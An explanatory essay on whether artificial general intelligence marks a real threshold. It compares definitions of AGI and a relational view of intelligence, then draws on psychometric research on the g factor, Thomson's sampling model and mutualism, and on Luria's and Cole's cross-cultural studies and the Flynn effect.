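# Whether artificial general intelligence has a threshold to cross

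## What it means to say that AGI has no threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities at least as broad as a human's. The term came into use in the early 2000s. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), writing in *Science*, its promoters wanted to return the field to its original aim of building a machine with a person's range of abilities, after decades in which the only programs that worked did one job or a few. AGI is now the declared goal of leading AI companies, and many people speak of it as a line that AI will one day cross.

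OpenAI's 2018 charter treats AGI as a state that can be reached. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it refers to "the path to AGI" and to effects that AI will have "before AGI". OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and start helping. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise makes sense only if AGI is a state that a project can be close to. OpenAI (2026) still stated its mission in terms of AGI in the policy agenda it published in June.

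Critics reply that the term refers to nothing definite. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the term "AI" itself, which in her view refers to no coherent set of technologies. The dispute is partly about words and partly about facts that experiments could settle, and separating the two starts with the definitions.

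### What the definitions ask for

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by which tasks count and whether the system must do them without further learning or only be able to learn them. The grid below uses these categories to compare definitions from OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of learning. It also includes the concept that Goldfeder and colleagues propose as a replacement for AGI.

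| Which tasks count | The system must do them | The system must learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | |
| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues: learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and fill gaps where humans are incapable |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills, over tasks within human experience |
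| The important part of what humans do | OpenAI: most economically valuable work. Nilsson: the jobs that people get paid for | |

The choice of column affects whether a system counts as AGI. A system with an enormous stock of stored skills that learned slowly could meet every definition in the middle column but would fail Chollet's. The row matters too, and one organisation can occupy more than one. On its website in 2024, OpenAI described AGI as “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, with no mention of paid work. A program that handled most office jobs without seeming clever would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but perhaps not the one on its website.

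The tasks included in the definition have also changed over time. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Researchers then learned that folding laundry is harder for machines than chess and, according to Mitchell, narrowed the definition to “cognitive tasks”. The nature of intelligence didn't require this change. The “coffee test”, usually credited to Steve Wozniak, still includes physical tasks, since it requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

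*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) identifies further choices of this kind. A definition may compare a system with one person or, as in some of Nick Bostrom's writing, with the combined intellect of humanity. It may consider only the system's results or also how the system gets them. The paper argues that technical work alone cannot settle such questions, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes a thing and expresses approval of it, as “healthy” does. If so, we should expect people who want different things from machines to define AGI differently.

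### Four claims inside one phrase

Someone who says that a company is “close to reaching AGI” usually implies four things together.

- The one-capacity claim: performance on many different tasks depends mostly on a single underlying quantity.
- The scaling claim: this quantity rises as systems get more computation, data and training.
- The threshold claim: a system becomes general at some point on that quantity, and people find the point, they do not choose it.
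- The independence claim: rankings and the threshold do not depend on the choice of tasks, tools or period.

A person can accept some of these claims and deny others. Temperature is a single quantity, and water boils at a temperature nobody chose, but a weather service decides where “a hot day” starts. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and expects machines to surpass people, seems to think the human level is like the start of a hot day. “The human level is an arbitrary point,” he told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Denying the threshold in this way is consistent with the one-capacity and scaling claims.

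The psychologist Gary Marcus instead doubts that scaling alone is the way to reach AGI. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, “Pure scaling will not get us to AGI.” But in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he still treats general intelligence as something real, with core properties (flexibility, generality and reliability) that present systems lack.

Someone can also believe in scale without believing in a single capacity. Suppose a laboratory adds more legal texts, chemistry and code to its training data every year, and the model learns each subject only from the material on that subject. Every score would rise. The full scaling claim would still be false, because there would be no common capacity to increase, but a graph of scores against computation would look just as good as if there were one.

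Someone can deny independence and still accept the other claims, as a simple example shows. A *task distribution* is the set of tasks on which someone judges a system, with the weight each task gets. Suppose one system scores 90 on programming and 40 on planning a household, while another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, both average 65. If programming gets 60% of the weight, the first system leads by 70 to 64, and if planning gets 60%, it trails by 60 to 66. The ranking changes with the weights even though the systems stay the same. Such reversals would be rare if one capacity drove most performance, so the claim that one does is not wholly separate from the claim of independence. But tools could still change the ranking, just as the best student without a calculator may not be the best with one.

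### The relational view

The relational view holds that intelligence is a relation between a system and a set of tasks, tools and standards, not a property of the system alone. Similarly, whether a key fits depends on both the key and the lock. Once someone has fixed the tasks, the tools and the pass mark, whether a system passes is a matter of fact, not opinion. Before that, on this view, calling a system "general" is neither true nor false. The view therefore rejects the independence claim, and with it the idea that there is a threshold to discover, but it is compatible with scaling.

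Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives this a formal shape. The expression AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) means that agent A counts as general relative to a family of tasks T, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computation, memory, time and tool use. The agent's average score is

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)],

the performance one should expect on a task τ drawn according to μ. Majumdar proves that the verdict can flip when μ changes. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, puts all the weight first on the good task and then on the bad one, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. This is valid but proves less than it appears to, because nobody who talks about AGI has a one-task test in mind.

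A further theorem shows that an agent loses its claim to breadth if a large enough share η of the weight moves onto a task it fails. The new distribution is the mixture (1 − η)μ + ηδ_bad, where δ_bad puts all its weight on the failed task. Majumdar calls the shifts that suffice “arbitrarily small”, but the theorem as stated needs η to be larger than the failure rate that the definition already tolerates. If a system may fail 5% of tasks, the guarantee covers only shifts of more than 5%. The mathematics therefore shows that “A is AGI” is an incomplete claim until someone specifies the tasks. It doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the task sets that sensible people would actually choose give different verdicts.

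Calling intelligence *historically situated* adds that the tasks, tools and standards depend on the schooling and technology of a particular time and society. One could accept that intelligence is relational but deny that it is historical by tying it to a permanently fixed set of tasks, as Legg and Hutter do. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan accepts that it is historical. He told Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now pass calculus, which almost nobody could have done a few centuries ago, but he does not think this makes them more intelligent than the adults of that time, because societies have shifted their teaching away from growing food and towards computation. On this account, a threshold for AGI depends on when it is set, so Minsky's from 1970 differs from OpenAI's from 2018.

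### What the view does not claim

According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion. Neither point implies that AI will stall. Scores could climb on every test for decades without any one of them marking the arrival of generality.

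Saying that AGI has no threshold also does not mean that machines cannot think. When a group of academics declared in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticized their functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. The relational view does not depend on who is right, because a system could meet every standard anyone sets without having a mind, or could think and still fail them all.

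The most persistent confusion is between the claim that AGI has no threshold and the complaint that AGI is hard to define. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, reports limited agreement on the term and no clear way to measure it. Someone can accept both findings and still expect a better definition to be discovered, just as chemists discovered what gold is after people had used the word for millennia. On the relational view, precise definitions are easy to write and there are many of them, each right for its own tasks, so there is no such discovery to wait for.

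### Who holds it, and how much of it

Few writers hold the whole view. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come close when they recommend Attard-Frost's account, in which agents, their environments and the people doing the measuring together produce intelligent performance. They admit that this account may make it harder to measure intelligence or compare systems in different settings. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a larger group, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, its capacity to learn any task, and its performance on data not used in training. They conclude that researchers should pursue several specific goals instead of one vague one, which could be sound advice even if a single general capacity existed.

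Mitchell addresses the one-capacity claim more directly. She writes that cognitive scientists mostly reject the idea of intelligence as one measurable amount that someone could raise or lower at will. In her account, they see it as a mixture of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to an evolutionary niche and dependent on a body and a culture. This is her reading of the field, not a poll result, and she leaves open whether AGI is a coherent idea.

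In a January 2026 *Psychology Today* column, *Could Artificial General Intelligence Be a Myth?*, John Nosta gave a popular version of the claim, suggesting that AGI is “not delayed, but conceptually misframed”. He argues that human intelligence is unified by an autobiographical self, which machines lack. That makes general intelligence depend on what a system is, so Nosta reaches the relational view's conclusion about AGI from a premise that the view does not need and partly contradicts.

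### What would count as evidence

Much of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Every benchmark contains a task distribution, even if its makers simply weighted every question equally. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure improvement.

Scores that rise and fall together across systems, like the general factor that psychologists extract from human tests, are limited evidence that general intelligence is one capacity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that such a pattern is compatible with one common cause and with many other causal structures. Scores would also move together if some models simply had more of every kind of data. *Transfer*, improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another, is better evidence. Majumdar proposes training one copy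 of an agent on a batch of tasks, leaving another without that experience, and testing both on fresh tasks under the same budget. But the fresh tasks come from the same distribution as the practice ones, so near-duplicates could produce the gain. A stronger test would hold back whole kinds of task from training. Gains limited to the kinds of task used in training would count against the claim, as would trade-offs between abilities, such as Gopnik's example of young children, who learn fast but plan badly.

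The scaling claim predicts that more computation, data and training will raise the common quantity when the tasks and tools stay the same. Improvement only on material that resembles the new training data would be evidence against it. Popular benchmarks are poor tests of this difference. Mitchell told Scientific American that exams written for people, such as the bar exam, do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability.

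If AGI has a real threshold, many unrelated abilities should arrive at about the same scale. Smooth growth would count against a threshold, and so would a jump that moves when researchers change how they score the abilities. Grading systems into levels does not settle whether a threshold exists. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks, or how many, separate a narrow system from a general one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, lists their scheme, which grades minimum performance, alongside one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that grades the amount and diversity of tasks an agent masters. A system could move up a level in one scheme but not in the other. The boundaries between levels may still be useful, just as the legal age of adulthood is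 useful even though lawmakers chose it.

Independence would gain support if rankings stayed the same when the tasks, the tools or the decade of the tests changed, and frequent reversals would undermine it. It could come close to true without any single capacity if one system did at least as well as all others on every task in a family, because no reweighting of those tasks could then put another system above it. A machine could be ahead of humans on every dimension of intelligence, which the writer Kevin Kelly overlooks when he infers that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Similarly, for pass marks, Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest average over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task, so an agent that passes on that task passes under any weighting. Somebody would still have to choose the family of tasks, the tools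 and the pass mark. The relational view would remain correct, but it would make little difference to anyone deciding which system to use or regulate.

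## Why human test scores go together

Psychologists made the one-capacity claim about people long before anyone made it about machines. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's results in school subjects with their performance on simple laboratory tests, such as hearing which of two notes was higher. Pupils who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. In a table of correlations between mental tests, nearly every entry is above zero, a pattern called the *positive manifold*. (A correlation of 1 means that one score can be predicted exactly from the other, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) Later researchers have found this pattern so often that hardly anybody disputes it, but they disagree about what produces it.

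### From a table of correlations to one factor

Spearman's main table comes from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. It covers their standing in four school subjects, their musical ability and their ear for pitch. The sample was tiny, as the school had 37 boys and the pitch figures come from the 22 who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
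| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

The correlations shrink fairly steadily towards the right and bottom of the table, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. A single common ability would produce this pattern. Suppose each score combines a common ability, g, with something specific to the test, and let aᵢ (the test's *loading*) be how strongly test i depends on g. The correlation between tests i and j is then aᵢaⱼ, so any two columns of the table should be proportional. In Spearman's table, the classics–maths correlation times the French–music one is 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40, which is close to classics–music times French–maths, 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42.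 He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses allow for several shared functions, which makes his conclusion more compatible with his later opponents' views than either side seems to have noticed.

Some of Spearman's bolder conclusions depended on a correction for measurement error. Among 24 children at a village school, measures of intelligence correlated at an average of only 0.38 with the ability to tell apart sounds, shades and weights. Spearman divided this by an estimate of how much measurement error had weakened it, got about 1, and inferred that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide. Researchers at Columbia University had found almost no correlation between their laboratory tests and students' course marks (0.06) or among the tests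 themselves (0.09). Spearman blamed the conditions of those experiments. He may have been right, but the strength of such correlations clearly depends on who takes the tests and under what conditions.

Researchers now often summarise such a table with a *principal component*, a weighted sum of the test scores. They first rescale every test to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so six tests have a total variance of six. Then they find the six weights, with squares adding up to one, that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the first *eigenvalue* of the correlation table R, the largest number λ for which some set of weights w satisfies Rw = λw. Dividing λ by the number of tests gives the share of the total variance that the component captures.

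For Spearman's table, the weights run from 0.46 for classics down to 0.36 for music, and the first eigenvalue is about 4.1, or 68% of the total variance. That is above the 40 to 60% that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives as typical for human tests. doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics* lists loadings for the eleven subtests of an IQ battery, and these give a share of 48%.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates out what is peculiar to each test before estimating what the tests share, so it gives slightly lower figures (63% for Spearman's six measures, going by doc.surf's loadings). The figure also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests correlates at 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5(K − 1). Dividing by K gives its share of the variance, which is 75% for two tests, 58% for six and 52.5% for twenty. Even six unrelated tests would give 17%. So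 "g explains half the variance" describes how a particular group of people scored on a particular set of tests, and does not mean that half of what happens in a mind comes from g.

### The evidence for a real capacity

If g belongs to people and not to the tests, psychologists who pick different tests should still find the same g. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart, mostly twins and their spouses or other relatives. The participants took three batteries whose designers had different ideas of what mental ability consists of. One battery produced 14 scores, another 17, and the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, 11. The tasks included explaining proverbs, matching rotated shapes, recalling digits and naming many uses for an object. Johnson and colleagues extracted a g from each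 battery separately and found that the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Some earlier checks had proved less because they compared versions of g extracted from a single battery by different statistical methods. These versions correlated at 0.93 to 0.999, but a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks shows that any two positively weighted sums of many positively correlated tests will correlate at nearly 1. The Minnesota study avoided much of this problem by comparing factors from different sets of tests.

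Its replication, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five test batteries, with an emphasis on perception and dexterity, and 500 Dutch seamen. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, which were as low as 0.77, involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of matrix puzzle. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) also found strong correlations between the g factors of six children's tests, in five samples of 83 to 200 people.

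This is good evidence for part of the independence claim as it applies to people, namely that their ranking stays largely the same when the tests change. But if scores follow a bell curve, two rankings that correlate at 0.95 still place one pair of people in ten in opposite orders, and at 0.77 they do so for more than one pair in five. The range of tests was also narrower than it sounds, because every battery consisted of tasks that psychologists could give and score in a testing session. None included running a farm or calming a frightened child.

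g also predicts things outside the testing room. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. The estimates for jobs have come down. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's widely cited review of 1998 put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Estimates of this kind include a correction for the fact that employers can observe only the people they hired, who usually vary less in ability than the applicants did. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had often overdone the correction, and arrived at 0.31. Squaring the correlations gives the share of differences in performance that ability accounts for, which falls from 26% to about 10%. An employer with thousands of applicants would still want that information.

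However, the fact that g predicts outcomes does not show that it is a single thing. A student's grade average predicts later grades, but nobody thinks the average is a capacity inside the student. Psychologists distinguish a *reflective* variable, which causes the scores, from a *formative* one, which results from them. Most intelligence researchers treat g as reflective. The three accounts below explain the same correlations without assuming that g causes the scores.

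### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's pattern can arise with no general factor at all. Two totals correlate if some of the same dice count towards both. When l dice are common to both totals, and the totals also contain m and k dice of their own, the correlation is

r = l / √((l + m)(l + k)).

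Thomson built ten imaginary tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's criterion to the table of correlations between the tests. If there is a general factor, the average correlation between the table's columns should be close to 1 after correction for sampling error. The dice gave 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to distinguish his table from one with a real general factor.

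He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". He also conceded that he had chosen his overlaps to give the pattern. His later theory no longer relied on hand-picked overlaps, and a small example shows how it works.

Suppose that a mind has 100 independent processes, that people vary equally in all of them, and that each test adds up a random 50. Two tests will share 25 processes on average, so their correlation will be about 25/√(50 × 50) = 0.5. (The overlap would mostly fall between 20 and 30, so actual correlations would mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.6.) If people take six such tests and every correlation is 0.5, the first principal component weights the tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. It therefore explains 3.5/6 = 58% of the variance, which is near the top of the range that psychologists report for g. Yet this mind has no general capacity,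 and only one or two of its 100 processes are used in all six tests.

The same setup reproduces the Minnesota result. If one battery has 14 tests and another has 17, and each test uses its own random 50 of the same hundred processes, the total scores on the two batteries correlate at about 0.94. The g factors, which leave out what is peculiar to each test, correlate at nearly 1. Different batteries would agree on g even if g were only the combined effect of many small processes, so their agreement doesn't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

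Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's argument assumes g. If test i draws on a fraction pᵢ of the processes, the expected correlation between tests i and j is √(pᵢpⱼ), which is Spearman's formula with √pᵢ as the loading. In Tredoux's view, a process that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into parts. The theory also doesn't explain why some tests draw on more of the mind than others.

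The algebra supports Tredoux, and g does measure something in the example, since each test correlates at about 0.71 with the total of all hundred processes. But the total is not a single capacity that could be strengthened to raise every score, which is what the one-capacity claim needs. Improving one process in one person raises only the scores on tests that draw on it, each by a little. Whether g is one cause or a sum of many therefore makes a practical difference, even though the correlation table looks the same.

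### Abilities that help each other, and shared bottlenecks

In Thomson's account, tests correlate because they share ingredients. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that separate abilities become linked as children develop because they help each other grow, a theory called *mutualism*. For example, a larger vocabulary might help a child follow explanations in arithmetic, and practice in reasoning might help the child work out what new words mean.

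A case with two abilities, x and y, shows how help turns into correlation. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that each would reach alone, and let m be the strength of the help. Growth stops when

x = K₁ + my and y = K₂ + mx.

Solving these equations gives x = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²), and y is the same with K₁ and K₂ exchanged, so each finished ability depends partly on the other's limit. If K₁ and K₂ vary independently and by the same amount from child to child, the finished abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.47 when m = 0.25, even though no common cause is at work. *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later paper by van der Maas and colleagues that describes g in this model as "an index variable without a causal role".

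Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived Thomson's idea in 2016 as *process overlap theory*. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as a sampling model with two kinds of processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as language or space, while executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, serve all domains. Most hard tests need some executive processes, so these are where tests overlap most. Executive processes can also act as bottlenecks. Someone with excellent spatial skills may fail a spatial puzzle after losing track of the steps, and may fail a verbal puzzle for the same reason.

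Process overlap theory is closer than Thomson's theory to Spearman's claim of a single capacity, because it includes some processes that matter on almost every test. Kovacs and Conway hold that there are several such processes and that no test uses them all. If these processes turned out to be a single mechanism, it would be hard to say how the theory still differed from Spearman's.

### What could separate the accounts

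Correlations from a single round of testing cannot show which account is right, because all the accounts predict them. Comparing how well more elaborate statistical models fit the data has not settled the question either. Models in which g acts directly on every test usually fit better than models in which g acts only through narrower abilities. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible reasons: the better-fitting model may be true, the measures of fit may favour it, or the data may come from a network of abilities that affect one another. Comparing these explanations required generating 3,000 artificial data sets whose origins were known. Nobody knows the origins of real scores, so the good fit of a model that includes g is weak evidence for a single cause.

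In principle, tests that each measured only one process could help show why scores correlate. The correlations would disappear if they arose only because tests share processes, but would remain if they had a common cause. However, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that strictly one-dimensional tests appear impossible to build.

Following children over time is more practical. Mutualism predicts that a child who rises above their own usual level in one ability will later do better than usual in others. Ren and colleagues reported this pattern for associative learning and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment from August 2026, reanalysed the study with simulated data and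 concluded that the evidence for these effects was inconclusive. According to *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, studies of mutual effects between ability and schoolwork often have only two rounds of testing, small or selective samples, or crude measures such as grades.

Training experiments would be a more direct test, because the accounts predict different patterns of transfer. On Spearman's account, training that raised g, the single underlying capacity, should improve every test roughly in line with its loading on g. On Thomson's account, only tests that share the trained processes should improve. On the mutualist account, the trained ability should improve first and others should follow. But a failure to find broad transfer would not refute Spearman, because the training might have improved a specific skill without raising g. A defender of g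 would have to say in advance what would raise it, and psychologists do not agree on what g is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that Spearman thought of it as mental energy and that others have proposed mental speed.

Thomson's theory is also hard to test. Tredoux reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, considered it too vague to falsify directly, while Hans Eysenck thought reaction-time data made it unlikely. The positive manifold is one of the most secure findings in psychology. It may have a single cause, but more than a century of correlations has not shown that it does.

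### Why g contains no threshold

Even if Spearman was right that g is a single capacity, it would not provide a line at which a mind becomes general. Researchers compute g from correlations, which depend only on how people differ. If everyone gained twenty points on every test, the correlations would stay the same, and so would everyone's g score relative to the others. Average scores did rise during the twentieth century, but a g score that compares people only with others tested at the same time would not show this rise. Similarly, an IQ of 100 is the average of the group that the test's makers used to set the scale, and does not mark a point at which any ability begins.

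As Krakauer points out, "general intelligence" (g) in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to g, however important it is. A population in which everybody did every task equally well would therefore have no g. Pocket calculators that can only add, subtract, multiply and divide would have a strong g if some were more reliable than others at all four operations. Someone who takes g as evidence that a system can reach human breadth is confusing two meanings of "general".

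*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in pigeons, and Krakauer cites earlier evidence of one in mice. These findings also suggest that the positive manifold does not depend on human schooling or language, though different tests could draw on the same processes in pigeons, as they could in children. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wrote that researchers had yet to validate this interpretation of g, particularly in primates. A pigeon's g score compares it only with the other pigeons in the experiment, not with people.

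## How measured intelligence changes with schooling and period

Two bodies of research show what happens to scores when schooling changes or decades pass, which a general factor cannot show. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave reasoning problems to villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. From the 1980s, James Flynn documented a rise in average IQ scores that had been going on for generations. Both bear mainly on the independence claim.

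### Luria's problems for villagers

Luria and his colleague Lev Vygotsky thought people reason with tools their society gives them. Michael Cole's *Foreword* (1976) to the English edition of Luria's study mentions one of their examples, the knotted ropes that some South American peoples used as memory aids. If the theory was right, a sudden change in society should change how people think. Soviet Central Asia looked like a good place to test this because the government was opening schools and merging farms into collectives there.

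Luria's memoir, *The Making of Mind*, describes five groups of participants from Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. Illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves had little contact with the new order. The other three groups were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm activists (many of them barely literate) and women at a teachers' school. Luria's team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the prepared tasks during these conversations as if they were riddles. Women interviewed the village women, since men could not enter their quarters.

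In one task, people had to say which of four drawn objects did not belong. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, saw a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and insisted on keeping all four because the tools were useless without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had left out the log, Rakmat supposed that the man had plenty of firewood. He also kept a pair of spectacles with a glass, a saucepan and a bottle, since someone with poor eyesight needs them to eat dinner. People with only a year or two of schooling immediately grouped the glass, the spectacles and the bottle because all three are made of glass.

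Shapes and colours gave similar results. Luria's villagers denied that two circular figures that differed in detail were alike, and one explained that the first was a coin and the second a moon. Many of the expert weavers among the women refused to sort skeins of wool by colour because every skein was different. Psychologists in Germany had found that people group circular figures together even when they differ in detail, and took this for a universal law of perception, but their participants had mostly been well educated.

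The best-known task used syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. Luria told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A villager of 37 answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see". A younger Uzbek who was listening concluded from the interviewer's words alone that the bears were white. Unschooled villagers did better when the problem concerned cotton, which they grew, though some had to be coaxed into saying that it would not grow in cold, damp England. Students with some education solved both kinds of problem immediately.

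Luria concluded that schooling and new kinds of work had produced new forms of thought within a few years. His memoir gives typical answers but does not say how many people gave them, and his groups differed in more than schooling. The activists planned production and assigned work, and officials or the activists themselves had presumably decided who took these roles. According to Cole, Luria also wanted support for his theory and evidence of the intellectual benefits of socialism. Critics in Moscow nevertheless complained that his findings insulted the villagers, and the full study did not appear in the Soviet Union until 1974.

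### Did they fail the question or reject it?

In later work in Liberia, Cole and Scribner (1974) report in *Culture and Thought* that unschooled Kpelle adults solved 33% of a set of verbal logic problems, mostly for the wrong reasons, while young adults at high school solved 90%. Children of 10 to 14 who had never been to school answered like the unschooled adults, and those who had reached third grade answered more like the high-school students. This is better evidence for an effect of schooling than Luria's comparison, because the children's results could not reflect experience of running a collective farm. The schooled children may still have come from unusual families.

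Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner doubted that the low scores showed an inability to reason. They thought the people tested had declined to work only from the premises given, and had instead added facts, changed the premises or answered from experience, as Luria's villager did when he said that only someone who had been to Novaya Zemlya could answer. These people's reasoning was often sound given the premises they used.

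An experiment by John Gay, which they describe, supports this reading. Gay used a folk tale in which two suitors threaten to kill a man unless he gives one of them his daughter and accepts that suitor's gifts. One suitor requires him to take money *and* sickness, the other money *or* sickness, and participants had to say which the man should choose. Three groups of Kpelle, two of them illiterate, gave the same share of wrong answers as 36 American college students. The Americans had more right answers only because about a fifth of the Kpelle answers were neither right nor wrong. Nearly all of these came when both gifts were bad, and some people said that the father would rather die than accept either man. Whether the Americans appear better at logic therefore depends on whether the marker counts correct answers or errors.

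But this explanation fits another of their experiments less well. Scribner asked people to repeat a problem immediately after hearing it for a second time, and many left out a premise they needed. In one problem, a chief's brother had given him either a goat or a chicken, and it was not a goat. The person repeating it left out the second statement, which was needed to work out the answer. People who had understood the problem but thought it silly should have been able to repeat it. Schooling seems to teach a way of listening to such problems as well as a willingness to take them seriously.

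Luria saw the change as a new way of thinking, while Cole was more inclined to see it as an old ability applied to a new kind of situation. If Cole is right, a defender of the one-capacity claim can reply that reasoning ability stayed the same and the test measured it poorly. Either way, the score reflects a habit that people learn in particular institutions, which counts against the independence claim. Cole and Scribner object more generally to treating a mental process as something a person "has" regardless of the problem situation, a position close to the relational view. They also found no evidence of a separate "primitive" logic, so their work does not support the idea that every culture reasons by its own rules.

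### Scores that rose, then fell

According to Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations*, Flynn used Luria's interviews to explain the rise in IQ scores. He thought that people had become used to reasoning about purely hypothetical situations.

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* cites estimates that scores on full IQ tests rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013, or two standard deviations on the usual scale. Scores rose by about 35 points on fluid tests, which call for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and by about 25 on crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 on a full test. Only about 2% of people score below that today, and clinicians have often used it as a cutoff in diagnosing intellectual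 disability. It is hard to believe that half the adults of 1909 were intellectually disabled, so the tests must partly measure something that people could lack without being incapable.

A machine that matched the average test-taker of 1909 would score far below the average of 2013. Anyone who sets a threshold at "the human level" therefore has to say which humans they mean, and no fact about the machine can settle that.

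Researchers measure the rise in test scores in two ways. They can give the same people an old and a new version of a test. If people score lower on the new version, its average must have been set using a more capable (or better practised) group. Researchers can also give one test to people born in different years. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used both methods with data from 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, tested at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. When they compared test versions, they found larger gains on performance tasks, such as copying patterns with blocks, than on verbal ones. When they compared birth years, they found modest differences in the opposite direction. Which abilities seem to have risen most can therefore depend on the method.

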